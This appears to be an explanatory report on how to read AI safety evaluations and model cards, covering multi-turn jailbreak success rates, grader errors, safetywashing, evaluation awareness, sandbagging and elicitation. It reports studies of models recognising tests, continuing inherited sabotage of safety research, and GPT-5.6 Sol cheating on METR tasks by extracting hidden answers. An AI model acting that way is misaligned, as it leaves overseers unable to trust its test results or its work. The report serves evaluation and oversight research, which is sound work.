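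The researchers also ran an experiment in which 22 participants chatted for a week with two partners, believing both were people. One partner was an automated agent built on commercial language models. The conversations stayed platonic, and on the last day each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of participants and the human partner 18%. The difference is only about six people, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the study measures what people did after talking to the model and compares it with what a human could achieve, which is the kind of comparison Vaccaro and colleagues want in safety research.

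A test that scored the agent's replies one at a time would probably have found nothing wrong. Even a test of the whole conversation might miss the harm, which lies in what the operator intends to do with the victim's trust. Evidence of that intention is more likely to appear in the operator's instructions to the model, or in a pattern of similar conversations across many accounts. For this kind of fraud, a reader should look for both a behaviour test and a safeguard test that covers account monitoring.

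In other cases the conversation does reveal the user's purpose. Business Standard reports an example from Anthropic's post in which a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may seem harmless, but together they show that the user intends to target vulnerable people. Anthropic therefore recommends judging the whole conversation, and fails the model if it responds inappropriately at any point.

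Counting a conversation as a failure if any reply is bad lowers a model's score. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a bad reply at each turn, and the turns are independent, its chance of at least one bad reply in ten turns is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. So a model that passes 99% of single-turn tests and 90% of ten-turn tests may be equally reliable at every turn. The lower figure is still the relevant one for users who have long conversations and for attackers who need only one harmful answer.

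Anthropic also recommends using one AI model to play the user, so that the simulated user can react to what the tested model writes. A fixed script may stop making sense as soon as the model gives an unexpected answer. The simulated conversation can also develop differently each time, which lets testers see how consistent the model is.

A simulated user may behave differently from a real one, for example by explaining itself more clearly than a person in distress or giving up at a different point. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for applicants to a $5 million grant programme, calls simulated users useful but imperfect. It asks researchers to state how the simulation may differ from real users and, where possible, to compare it with real patterns of use. A card that reports "multi-turn testing" without explaining who or what played the user leaves out much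 of what a reader needs to judge the result.

Who designs the test also matters. Anthropic recommends that measurement specialists decide how to sample and score the responses, while subject experts identify realistic risks and decide what a good response would be. These experts might be psychologists, biologists or political scientists, depending on the harm. For self-harm, a clinician is particularly useful in borderline cases, where an engineer could easily mistake a warm but dangerous reply for a supportive one. Under the guidance for grant applicants, tests should also vary by region and language, because slang, coded terms and crisis services differ from place to place.

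The same guidance suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex multi-turn tests and at least 1,000 for simpler single-turn ones. These minimums are reasonable for comparing models that fail fairly often, but too low to show that a severe failure is rare. If a model has no failures in 100 conversations, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three from the previous section.

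Anthropic bases its recommendations on its own experience, so they are informed advice rather than experimental results. Readers can also use them to judge Anthropic's own cards. A good card includes the number of turns, how the user was simulated or who played the user, and whether one bad reply fails the whole conversation.

### Cisco's comparison of single-turn and multi-turn tests

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the networking and security company Cisco, shows the size of the difference between the two formats most clearly. Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models, which are available only through their developers' services, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts, for a total of 30,090. The multi-turn tests consisted of 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's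 answers.

The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain harmful output, so lower is better. Five of the models show the range of results:

| Model | Single-turn attack success rate | Multi-turn attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |

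Grok 4.1 Fast and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite are practically tied on single-turn attacks, but on multi-turn attacks Nova 2 Lite has the best result of all 15 models and Grok has the worst. GPT-5.4 falls within the Claude models' range of 2.19% to 3.64% on single-turn attacks but comes tenth on multi-turn attacks, behind the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano. A buyer who chose between these models by their single-turn scores could easily pick the wrong one for a product used for long conversations.

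It is less clear how much of the change comes from the extra turns. If the attackers had made the same requests in both formats, the extra turns should have helped them, or at least not hurt. Yet all three Amazon models did far better in the multi-turn test. This suggests that the tests differ in other ways, perhaps in their topics or in how they count an attempt. The results show that a single-turn score poorly predicts the score on this multi-turn test, but they don't isolate the effect of conversation length.

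Cisco's multi-turn figures are also hard to compare with those from a test that follows Anthropic's rule, because Cisco calculated its rate per attack and an average conversation contained about 4.8 attacks. An 11% success rate per attack could mean that about 11% of conversations produced harmful output, if the successes all occurred in the same conversations, or as many as 54%, if each success occurred in a different one.

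Small differences in the multi-turn column need caution for a similar reason. Claude Opus 4.6 had a rate of 16.20%, about five percentage points higher than Opus 4.5. With roughly 466 attacks per model, that difference would be statistically significant if every attack were independent. But attacks in the same conversation probably aren't independent, and there were only about 97 conversations per model. If we count conversations instead of attacks, the difference could easily be due to chance. The gap between Nova 2 Lite and Grok is far too large to be due to chance either way.

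Conley and Chang acknowledge several other limits. They tested the models without the filters and instructions of a finished product, so their results don't measure what a customer would face. They chose prompts partly because they were already known to succeed often, so the resulting rates don't estimate how often real users get harmful answers. They also relied on existing labels for whether each attack had worked and did not recheck them.

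Cisco has a commercial interest in the conclusion. In its summary of the report, Cisco argues that customers need protection outside the model if no model is safe against repeated attempts, and says the findings inform products such as Cisco AI Defense. That is a reason to want the same comparison from someone who doesn't sell such protection, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

The academic research that Cisco cites mostly agrees that models are more vulnerable in multi-turn conversations. According to Conley and Chang, Singhania and colleagues found models 71% more vulnerable after five-turn conversations than in single-turn tests. That is much smaller than the ninefold increase for GPT-5.4, and the Amazon results go the other way. Cisco's earlier study of eight open-weight models found multi-turn rates two to ten times as high as single-turn ones. The size of the effect evidently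 depends on the models and the attacks, so multiplying a single-turn score by a standard factor won't give a reliable estimate of multi-turn risk.

Cisco recommends a manual review whenever a model's single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. This rule would flag Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate, and clear Claude Opus 4.5, whose rate rose fivefold from single-turn to multi-turn. A reader is better off looking at the multi-turn rate itself, together with the severity of the harm. Most published safety benchmarks are single-turn, so the first step is to check whether the model card reports a multi-turn rate. OpenAI's newer jailbreak test, which is based on whole conversations, is an example of a multi-turn test.

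### Testing the model in the setting where people use it

A model may behave differently depending on how people access it and what it can operate. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that some misuse rare in text-only tests appeared when the model operated a graphical interface, the windows and buttons a person normally clicks. A refusal score from a chat test would have made the model look safer than it was when operating someone's computer.

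One possible explanation is that refusal training relies heavily on text conversations, where users usually state a harmful request in words. On a computer, the same task may consist of ordinary steps such as opening a file, filling in a form and pressing a button. Whatever the cause, a reader should list the ways people can use a product and look for behaviour tests of each. If the developer sells a model that can operate a browser and a desktop, chat results alone don't support a claim that the model refuses misuse.

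In its guidance for grant applicants, Anthropic advises against measuring a consumer chatbot's risks through the API, the connection that software developers use, because the API may lack the chatbot's instructions and filters. Likewise, a test of the chatbot is poor evidence about a coding tool built on the same model. Anthropic also asks researchers to include images, audio or documents in their tests if these contribute to the harm.

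Even a single setting can change the result. When Cisco switched on reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem before answering, the multi-turn attack success rate for Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 88.30% to 43.47%. Reasoning does not always make models safer, since Claude models did better with it disabled in one of the jailbreak tests OpenAI ran in 2025. A card should give results for every setting customers can choose, or at a minimum for the least safe one.

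Some harms happen mostly outside the computer. As the first section explained, written biology tests give little evidence about laboratory work. Epoch AI thinks that answering sceptics who see this work as the real obstacle will probably require studies in which people do it with and without a model's help. Such studies are slow and need strict safety controls, so few cards will contain one.

### Whether safety scores only track general ability

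A safety score can also rise for reasons that have little to do with safety. If a benchmark uses factual questions, a more knowledgeable model will do better on it, even if the developer has done no safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tests how often this happens. The title refers to presenting gains in general ability as progress in safety.

They began with a table of scores, B, that had one row per model and one column for each of 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the combination of columns along which the models differ most. The weights in this combination are called PC₁, and the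 general ability of model i is its weighted total:

Capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the capability scores of the 26 chat models in the study. Finally, the researchers ranked the models by general ability and by each safety benchmark, and used Spearman's correlation to measure how well the two rankings agreed. A result of 100% means identical rankings, 0% means no relationship and −100% means opposite rankings. They reversed some scores so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

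| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get round its refusals | −31.4% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacks hazardous biological knowledge | −87.5% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so by this measure ETHICS and TruthfulQA were about as good at measuring general ability as tests designed for that purpose. Around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. On WMDP, more capable models scored as less safe, because models that know more in general also have more dangerous knowledge. The jailbreak correlation of −31.4% is based on only 26 models, so it is compatible with no relationship at all.

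A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. People benefit if a model repeats fewer misconceptions, even if this happens only because the model is bigger. Ren and colleagues conclude only that such properties will probably improve without special effort, and that developers shouldn't present the improvement as the result of safety work. They also point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. A test with random scores would have a correlation near zero.

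The distinction can apply within a single benchmark. In BBQ, the social bias test from the first section, some questions lack the information needed to answer them, so a model has to avoid falling back on a stereotype. Scores on these questions had a correlation of −37.3% with general ability. Other questions supply the missing information and mainly test reading comprehension, and scores on them had a correlation of 76.8%. BBQ includes the second kind for comparison, but the researchers found that Google DeepMind had reported results on it as a safety metric. A reader who sees "BBQ" in a card should check which part the score comes from.

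Cisco cites this study to support its claim that single-turn benchmarks often track ability more than safety. The figures don't support that claim for the tests most like Cisco's own. Ren and colleagues ran three kinds of jailbreak on HarmBench, one of the single-turn benchmarks that Cisco names, and scores on all three had low or negative correlations with general ability. Single-turn jailbreak tests may be too easy or unrealistic, but this study gives no reason to think they mainly measure general ability.

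The exact correlations are now out of date. The models included Llama 2 and Llama 3 and ranged from very small to fairly large, which tends to produce stronger correlations than a comparison of today's leading models would. Most of them also worked only as chatbots. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audited benchmarks for agents and found a median correlation between them of only 0.22, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. More capable models tended to be better at resisting hidden instructions in InjecAgent, but they tended to score worse on safety in AgentHarm, which tests whether agents refuse harmful tasks.

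Those patterns are tentative. When the researchers repeated the analysis with rankings instead of raw scores, a standard comparison with random data showed no common factor worth keeping. They declined to infer that a general "safety" quality explained the scores. This fits the low agreement Li and colleagues found between agent benchmarks. If a developer averages several of these benchmarks into one safety score, that score may not measure any actual property of the model.

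A reader of a model card can compare the new model's truthfulness score with the scores of models of similar general ability. If it is no higher, the developer has shown that the model is more capable, and perhaps more useful, but not that its safety training worked. A more convincing card compares versions of the same model with and without the safety measure.

### When the grader is wrong

Developers usually have an AI model grade the answers, because people can't read tens of thousands of them. The score then depends on the grader's judgement as well as the tested model's behaviour. For example, as the previous section described, OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's low hate score to translations that its policies allow.

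GPT-5.5 failed on 13.2% of the items and its predecessor on 5.7%. If all the predecessor's failures were genuine, 57% of GPT-5.5's would have to be permitted translations for the grading error to explain the whole difference. OpenAI didn't say how many were permitted translations, so a reader can't check whether the error was that large.

Grading errors can also hide real differences. Let h be the true share of harmful answers, s the share of those that the grader catches, and f the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. The failure rate in the card will be:

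Reported rate = s × h + f × (1 − h)

Suppose the grader catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable ones. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time will have a reported rate of 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the flagged answers will actually be acceptable. A second model that gives harmful answers twice as often will have a reported rate of 3.8%, which is only about 30% higher.

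These errors are systematic. Business Standard reports Anthropic's warning that AI graders may miss harmful information or give higher scores to longer answers or to models from their own developer. A grader may also accept a harmful answer because it includes a warning. Training a new model to add more warnings could then raise its safety score without changing the information it provides. The guidance for grant applicants therefore suggests grading with a different model from the ones being tested.

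Grading errors like these can change which company looks better. In the 2025 comparison, OpenAI accounted for the grader's mistakes in one jailbreak test and found that the Claude models performed about as well as its own o3 model. The uncorrected results would have shown a difference between the companies that came partly from grading errors.

Anthropic recommends checking graders against human experts and reporting how often they agree. This check is necessary, but the agreement rate alone can mislead. If 2% of the answers in a sample are harmful, a grader that marks every answer as safe will agree with the experts 98% of the time and miss every harmful one. A good card reports the share of harmful answers that the grader caught and the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flagged, based on a sample with enough harmful answers to measure the first. It should also report how often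 the experts agreed with one another, since a grader can't reliably match human judgement on cases where the humans disagree.

Long conversations are harder to grade. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies, and one flagged reply fails the conversation, about 10% of safe ten-turn conversations will fail. A developer who moves from single replies to whole conversations therefore needs to check the grader again on whole conversations, ideally by having experts read a sample of both the passes and the failures.

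## Checking whether the model behaves in tests as it does in use

Even a realistic test with an accurate grader can give a score that doesn't reflect how the model behaves in use. The model may recognise the test and act differently, it may reach its score by a shortcut, or the testers may not have brought out its full ability. These problems distort scores in different ways, so each needs a separate check.

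| Problem | Capability test | Behaviour test |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises the test | Score too low if the model holds back | Model usually looks safer than it is |
| The model takes a shortcut | Score too high if cheating counts as success, possibly too low if it counts as failure | Model looks safer if it satisfies the grader without behaving well |
| The testers elicit too little | Score too low | Testers find fewer failures, so the model looks safer |

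Counting cheating as success in a capability test makes a model look more dangerous than it is, while the other errors mostly make it look safer.

Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour score, though. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which changing models' awareness of testing shifted their safety behaviour in different directions. For example, a model that thinks a scenario is fictional might go along with a plot it would otherwise reject.

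### How testers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. Only acting on it distorts a score, but most measurements cover whether the model recognises the test or says so.

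System cards usually report how often a model mentions being in a test. An AI grader searches the model's written reasoning for such remarks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used this method in simulations where models assisted with AI safety research. With reasoning switched on, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 17.1% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned one, but the testers couldn't read its reasoning, so its result isn't comparable.

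These rates also depend on how testers count. In the same study, the AI model running the test could rewind a conversation and try again if the tested model became suspicious, so counting only the last version of each conversation tends to give a lower rate than averaging over all versions. A model that mentions its suspicion also doesn't necessarily act on it. Models often raised the possibility of a test, did the task anyway, and later reasoned as if the situation were real.

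A model can talk about being tested more often without recognizing tests much more often. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a web summary of Anthropic's findings, Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more remarks about being tested than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a different way of phrasing them.

Testers can also ask the model directly, either by showing it two transcripts and asking which is the test, or by asking at the end of a conversation whether it was one. This measures whether the model can tell the difference, but the question itself may prompt a suspicion that the model didn't have while it was working. The two methods can give opposite trends. Donnelly and colleagues quote results from the UK's AI Security Institute for two successive models:

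| Model | Identified tests when asked | Mentioned a test unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.5% | 2.3% |

Someone who saw only the last column would think the problem had nearly gone away. The middle column also needs to be read alongside how often the model mistakes real use for a test, because a model that answered "test" every time would identify 100% of tests.

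The remaining method looks inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. A linear probe is a simple classifier that searches for a pattern in the numbers a model computes as it processes text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could separate tests from real use in every model examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Given one test and one real conversation, such a probe would score the test higher more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a probe may respond to differences in style between the two sets of text, even if the model hasn't recognised the tests.

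To check such methods, Donnelly and colleagues built a model to put a special symbol in its answer when it recognises a test. They tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal signals with ten probes and two other kinds of tool, but none did so reliably. Some of these failures may be due to the symbol itself, which probably doesn't appear every time the model recognises a test. Without special instructions, it appeared in 90.8% of answers to MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark, but in none of the answers to HarmBench's harmful requests. The original model had said it suspected a test in 14% of its HarmBench answers.

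Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 with one of these tools, an activation oracle, which is a model that describes another model's internal state in words. Anthropic sampled 50 points in each transcript of a staged blackmail test and flagged the transcript if the description of any point mentioned a test. By this measure, Opus 4.6 had very high rates of unspoken awareness that it was being tested. But this rule is prone to false alarms. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test at only 2% of points, and its errors were independent, it would flag 64% of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing (1 − 0.98^50).

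Such rates are easier to interpret when compared with rates from real use. Robo Rhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* (2026) describes second-hand another Anthropic tool, which translates internal signals into text. The tool detected suspicion of testing in 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and in under 1% of real Claude sessions. If those figures are right, ordinary programming benchmarks can also raise suspicion, and the tool doesn't detect it everywhere.

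### The UK institute's sabotage study

UK AISI's later study, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, shows how evaluation awareness limits what a good result can show. Models acted as research agents inside an AI company in 297 scenarios. The institute tested pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, along with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AI graders and human reviewers found no case in which a model started to sabotage the research on its own.

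By the rule of three, no failures in 297 independent trials would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1%. That limit applies to real research only if the models behave the same way there, which is in doubt. When asked, all the models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use. The institute says it can't rule out that they behaved differently because they recognised the tests.

The institute also tested what a model does when it takes over work in which sabotage has already begun. It could correct the problem, report it, or carry on:

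| Model | Actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |

When the earlier work included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it, the model's reasoning and visible output disagreed 65% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The institute doesn't know why the rates differ.

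These results are less direct evidence about spontaneous sabotage, because models may never inherit work like this in practice. But they are harder to attribute to evaluation awareness, because a model trying to look good in a test would presumably stop the sabotage. Opus 4.7's zero is more ambiguous, since either better behaviour or better recognition of the test could explain it.

### More realistic tests

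Souly and colleagues distinguish two kinds of clue that can reveal to a model that it is being tested. Some come from the environment, such as a simulated user who behaves implausibly or a tool that returns obviously fake data. Others come from the task itself, because few real users ask a model to do something as sensitive as retrain its successor. Better simulation can remove the clues in the environment, but removing those in the task may leave nothing to test.

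When the researchers reran ordinary coding tasks in an improved simulator, the best model could tell the results from real coding sessions only 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The sabotage scenarios were still recognisable as tests in the same simulator, and the models' reasoning often pointed to the high stakes of the situation.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports a similar effort. Petri is an open-source tool in which one AI model tests another by simulating its user and environment. Anthropic rewrote the scenarios and added a classifier that sends back the simulating model's implausible moves before the tested model sees them. On Claude models, the median relative drop in spoken awareness of being tested was 21.7% with the new scenarios, 37.2% with the classifier, and 47.3% with both.

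The rate that remains after a relative drop depends on the starting rate. For example, a fall of 47.3% would take a model from 30% to about 16%, which could still affect many of its results. Anthropic also used spoken awareness both to guide its rewriting of the scenarios and to measure whether the rewriting had worked. It expects unspoken awareness to fall as well but has no concrete evidence yet of how much.

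Making a test more realistic can also make opportunities to misbehave harder to notice. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative in the new version, but when Anthropic read the transcripts, it found that some models had missed the opportunities because these now came later and among more mundane material. A card that reports better behaviour on a more realistic test should therefore also report how often the model noticed the opportunity.

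### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do so to avoid extra safeguards, or because a person told it to. Sandbagging especially undermines claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since those claims rely on low scores.

Anthropic looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests. Another Claude model graded the transcripts for refusals, deliberate errors and unhelpfulness, and a researcher reviewed the suspicious ones. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging. It then compared successive versions of the model on about 200 tasks and found eight on which scores had clearly dropped during training. It attributed six of the drops to causes such as refusals, which didn't affect a version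 trained without refusals. It could not fully explain the other two, both on tests related to weapons of mass destruction, but thought they were probably harmless variation.

This check is better than most, but comparing versions can't reveal a model that held back equally throughout training, and reading transcripts can't reveal one that gives no sign of its intention. Anthropic concedes that subtle, unspoken sandbagging "could easily go undetected", although it thinks current models would be unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes revealing it.

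### Is the effect still small?

Experiments that change evaluation awareness provide the best evidence that it matters little. Anthropic weakened several internal signals associated with being in a test and reran its behaviour tests on Opus 4.6. Weakening one of them moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. The rate rose above the normal rates for Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but stayed below Sonnet 4.5's. Misbehaviour stayed near zero in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, and scores on two biology tasks didn't change significantly.

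Anthropic offers two explanations for the increase. One is that Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in practice than its scores suggest. The other is that suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be equally suspicious of a real attacker. The experiment can't distinguish between them.

The near-zero blackmail result is also less reassuring than it looks, because it may come largely from the model still recognising the scenario as staged. After the intervention, the model almost stopped mentioning tests, but Anthropic's activation oracle still detected fairly high rates of unspoken awareness that it was being tested.

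Other findings are mixed. In Petri 2.0, most models misbehaved about as often in the more realistic tests as in the old ones. Donnelly and colleagues cite two studies that added or removed remarks about testing. In one, this had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. In the other, it changed how often models took covert actions.

Developers have become more cautious about assuming that models behave in tests as they do in use. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that its measures of awareness are imperfect. In its May card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic mentions "some concerning hints related to evaluation awareness". In a separate study of simulated deployments, it chose transcripts in which the model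 never mentioned a test, but called this "far from enough" to rule out subtler awareness. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", which it attributes to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not to a new measurement of awareness.

The evidence supports the claim that awareness of being tested has had modest effects on most of the behaviour that developers have managed to test this way. It doesn't show that the effects are small in general, because developers rely on the same imperfect tools to measure awareness and to confirm that an experiment has removed it. Kumari reports that Anthropic bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts and also maintains safety arguments that don't depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring models in use. This response seems right. If a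 card's case for good behaviour rests on staged tests alone, it deserves less trust.

### Cheating and the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

A model can also get a high score without doing the task as intended, as OpenAI's agents tried to do in the Hugging Face incident. The effect on results varies widely. When Anthropic improved its detection of cheating on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic questions, it found three more cases, and Opus 4.6's score fell from 53.1% to 53.0%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, one estimate changed by a factor of at least 24 depending on how cheating was treated.

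In June, METR (2026) set out to measure that model's time horizon on software tasks, using a success rate of 50% instead of the UK institute's 80%. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids as cheating. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard software.

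| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, but nobody knows whether it could have. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving these attempts out avoids both problems but removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

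METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, but any of them could look authoritative if it appeared alone in a model card or headline. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest figure would put it far ahead of Opus 4.6.

METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and that its software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores. The conclusion may well be right, but those scores came from OpenAI, the model's developer.

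OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI did give METR unusually good access, including to the model's raw reasoning and a version without the usual restrictions.

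Cheating on tests makes a model's capability harder to measure, but it is also evidence about how the model behaves. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If a future model misbehaved far less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. A falling cheating rate is therefore reassuring only if the developer can show that its detection still works. The rate can also depend on how the task is worded, so comparing models requires giving them the same instructions.

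### Bringing out the model's full ability

Elicitation can change a capability score as much as a new model can. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, a model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy computation. Opus 4.6's best speed-up was 190-fold with the company's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work) and 427-fold with an experimental one.

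Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speed-up equals about 8 hours of expert work and a 300-fold speed-up about 40 hours. The same model's two results therefore represent just under a day's work and more than a week's. Both exceeded the test's 100-fold threshold, so the verdict didn't change, but it would have with a 300-fold threshold. Anthropic took the gap as a sign that its tools were holding the model back. It also found that Opus 4.6 had used forbidden solutions in two parts of a kernel test, so readers should look for confirmation that a record like this one was set within the rules.

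The software around a model can also affect its score. Anthropic ran GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and got 57.5% with a common scaffold and 64.7% with OpenAI's own. More computation usually helps, but Opus 4.6 scored 62.7% on MCP-Atlas, another test of tool use, at its high effort setting and 59.5% at the maximum. A good card therefore gives results for several settings, not just the highest.

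In studies with people, elicitation includes how much time they get. Anthropic asked participants to write virology protocols with a model's help and counted the critical failures, meaning errors serious enough to ruin a protocol:

| Model | Time allowed | Average score | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 | 5.6 |

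Opus 4.6 looks less helpful than its predecessor, but the results also improve in step with the time allowed. Anthropic acknowledges that the conditions may explain some of the differences. All three results are well above its limit of 1.8 failures for a rule-out, so more time might not have changed the conclusion. Still, the trial can't show that the newer model is less dangerous.

Sometimes it is right to disregard a score. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6's result on one test of sabotage ability had little value because the testing had clearly failed to bring out the model's full ability, and Anthropic had no replacement ready. Admitting this is much better than presenting a low score as reassurance, though it leaves a gap in the evidence.

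### What a card should report

| Problem | A good card reports | A poor card reports |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | Spoken rate and how testers counted it; accuracy when asked, including mistakes on real conversations; any internal evidence; whether behaviour changes with awareness | Only a low or falling spoken rate |
| Deliberate underperformance | How many transcripts testers checked and how; unexplained drops between versions; what the check could miss | "No sandbagging found", with no method |
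| Shortcuts | Definition of cheating; how testers looked for it; how often they found it; scores under each treatment | One score, with no account of cheating |
| Elicitation | Tools, prompts, effort, time and budget; best and standard results; whether scores were still rising at the limit | A low score from a single set-up |

A card should also disclose whether the developer used the model to debug the tests it was given or analyse their results. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively for both under time pressure, and warns that a misaligned model could influence the tests this way. It considered the risk insignificant, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals in the model. But that finding came partly from the evaluations themselves, so a reader should look for checks by people or by a different model.

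## Working out what the scores say about risk

Risk depends on how often a harm is likely to happen and how bad it would be. A failure rate on a set of prompts measures neither, even if it is accurate and the test is realistic. To judge risk, a reader also needs to know how the developer chose the prompts, how often people make such requests, and what happens after a harmful answer.

### Two failure rates for the same model

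OpenAI published two figures on how often GPT-5.5 breaks its harassment policy. The model failed 17.8% of the harassment items in the Production Benchmarks. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of turns would break the policy in conversations representative of ordinary use. The first figure is roughly 320 times the second.

The 17.8% and 0.056% figures can both be right because they are shares of different things. The 17.8% is a share of conversations that OpenAI picked because earlier models had handled them badly, so quoting it alone could make it sound as if nearly one in five of all conversations went wrong. The 0.056% is a share of all turns, most of which presumably have nothing to do with harassment, and could hide how badly the model handles the hard cases if quoted alone.

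OpenAI produced the second figure by taking real conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, removing identifying details, and having GPT-5.5 write a new last reply. An automated grader then labelled the new replies. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and tests it on four of OpenAI's releases. The method also reduces evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A detector based on GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests but flagged only 5.4% of real conversations, and it flagged regenerated conversations at close to that lower rate.

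OpenAI admits several biases. People's use of the model changes over time, and the method can't fully recreate the context of the original conversation. When OpenAI regenerated GPT-5.4's own replies, the failure rates differed from those in its real traffic, so the method itself introduces errors. The estimate also ignores filters outside the model, which should lower the failure rate in the real product. The sample in the study by Williams and colleagues left out business customers, software developers, conversations with attached files, and temporary chats, which people with something to hide may well prefer.

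The researchers, who work at OpenAI, compared their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with what happened after its release. The last two columns show policy violations per 100,000 replies:

| Category | Failures on hard prompts | Forecast | Measured after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 1.3 | 4.6 |

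Harassment looks three times as bad as sexual content on the hard prompts, but sexual content that broke the policy was 1.7 times as common as harassment in real use. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 also both had perfect scores on the hard extremism prompts, even though the measured rate of extremism rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000.

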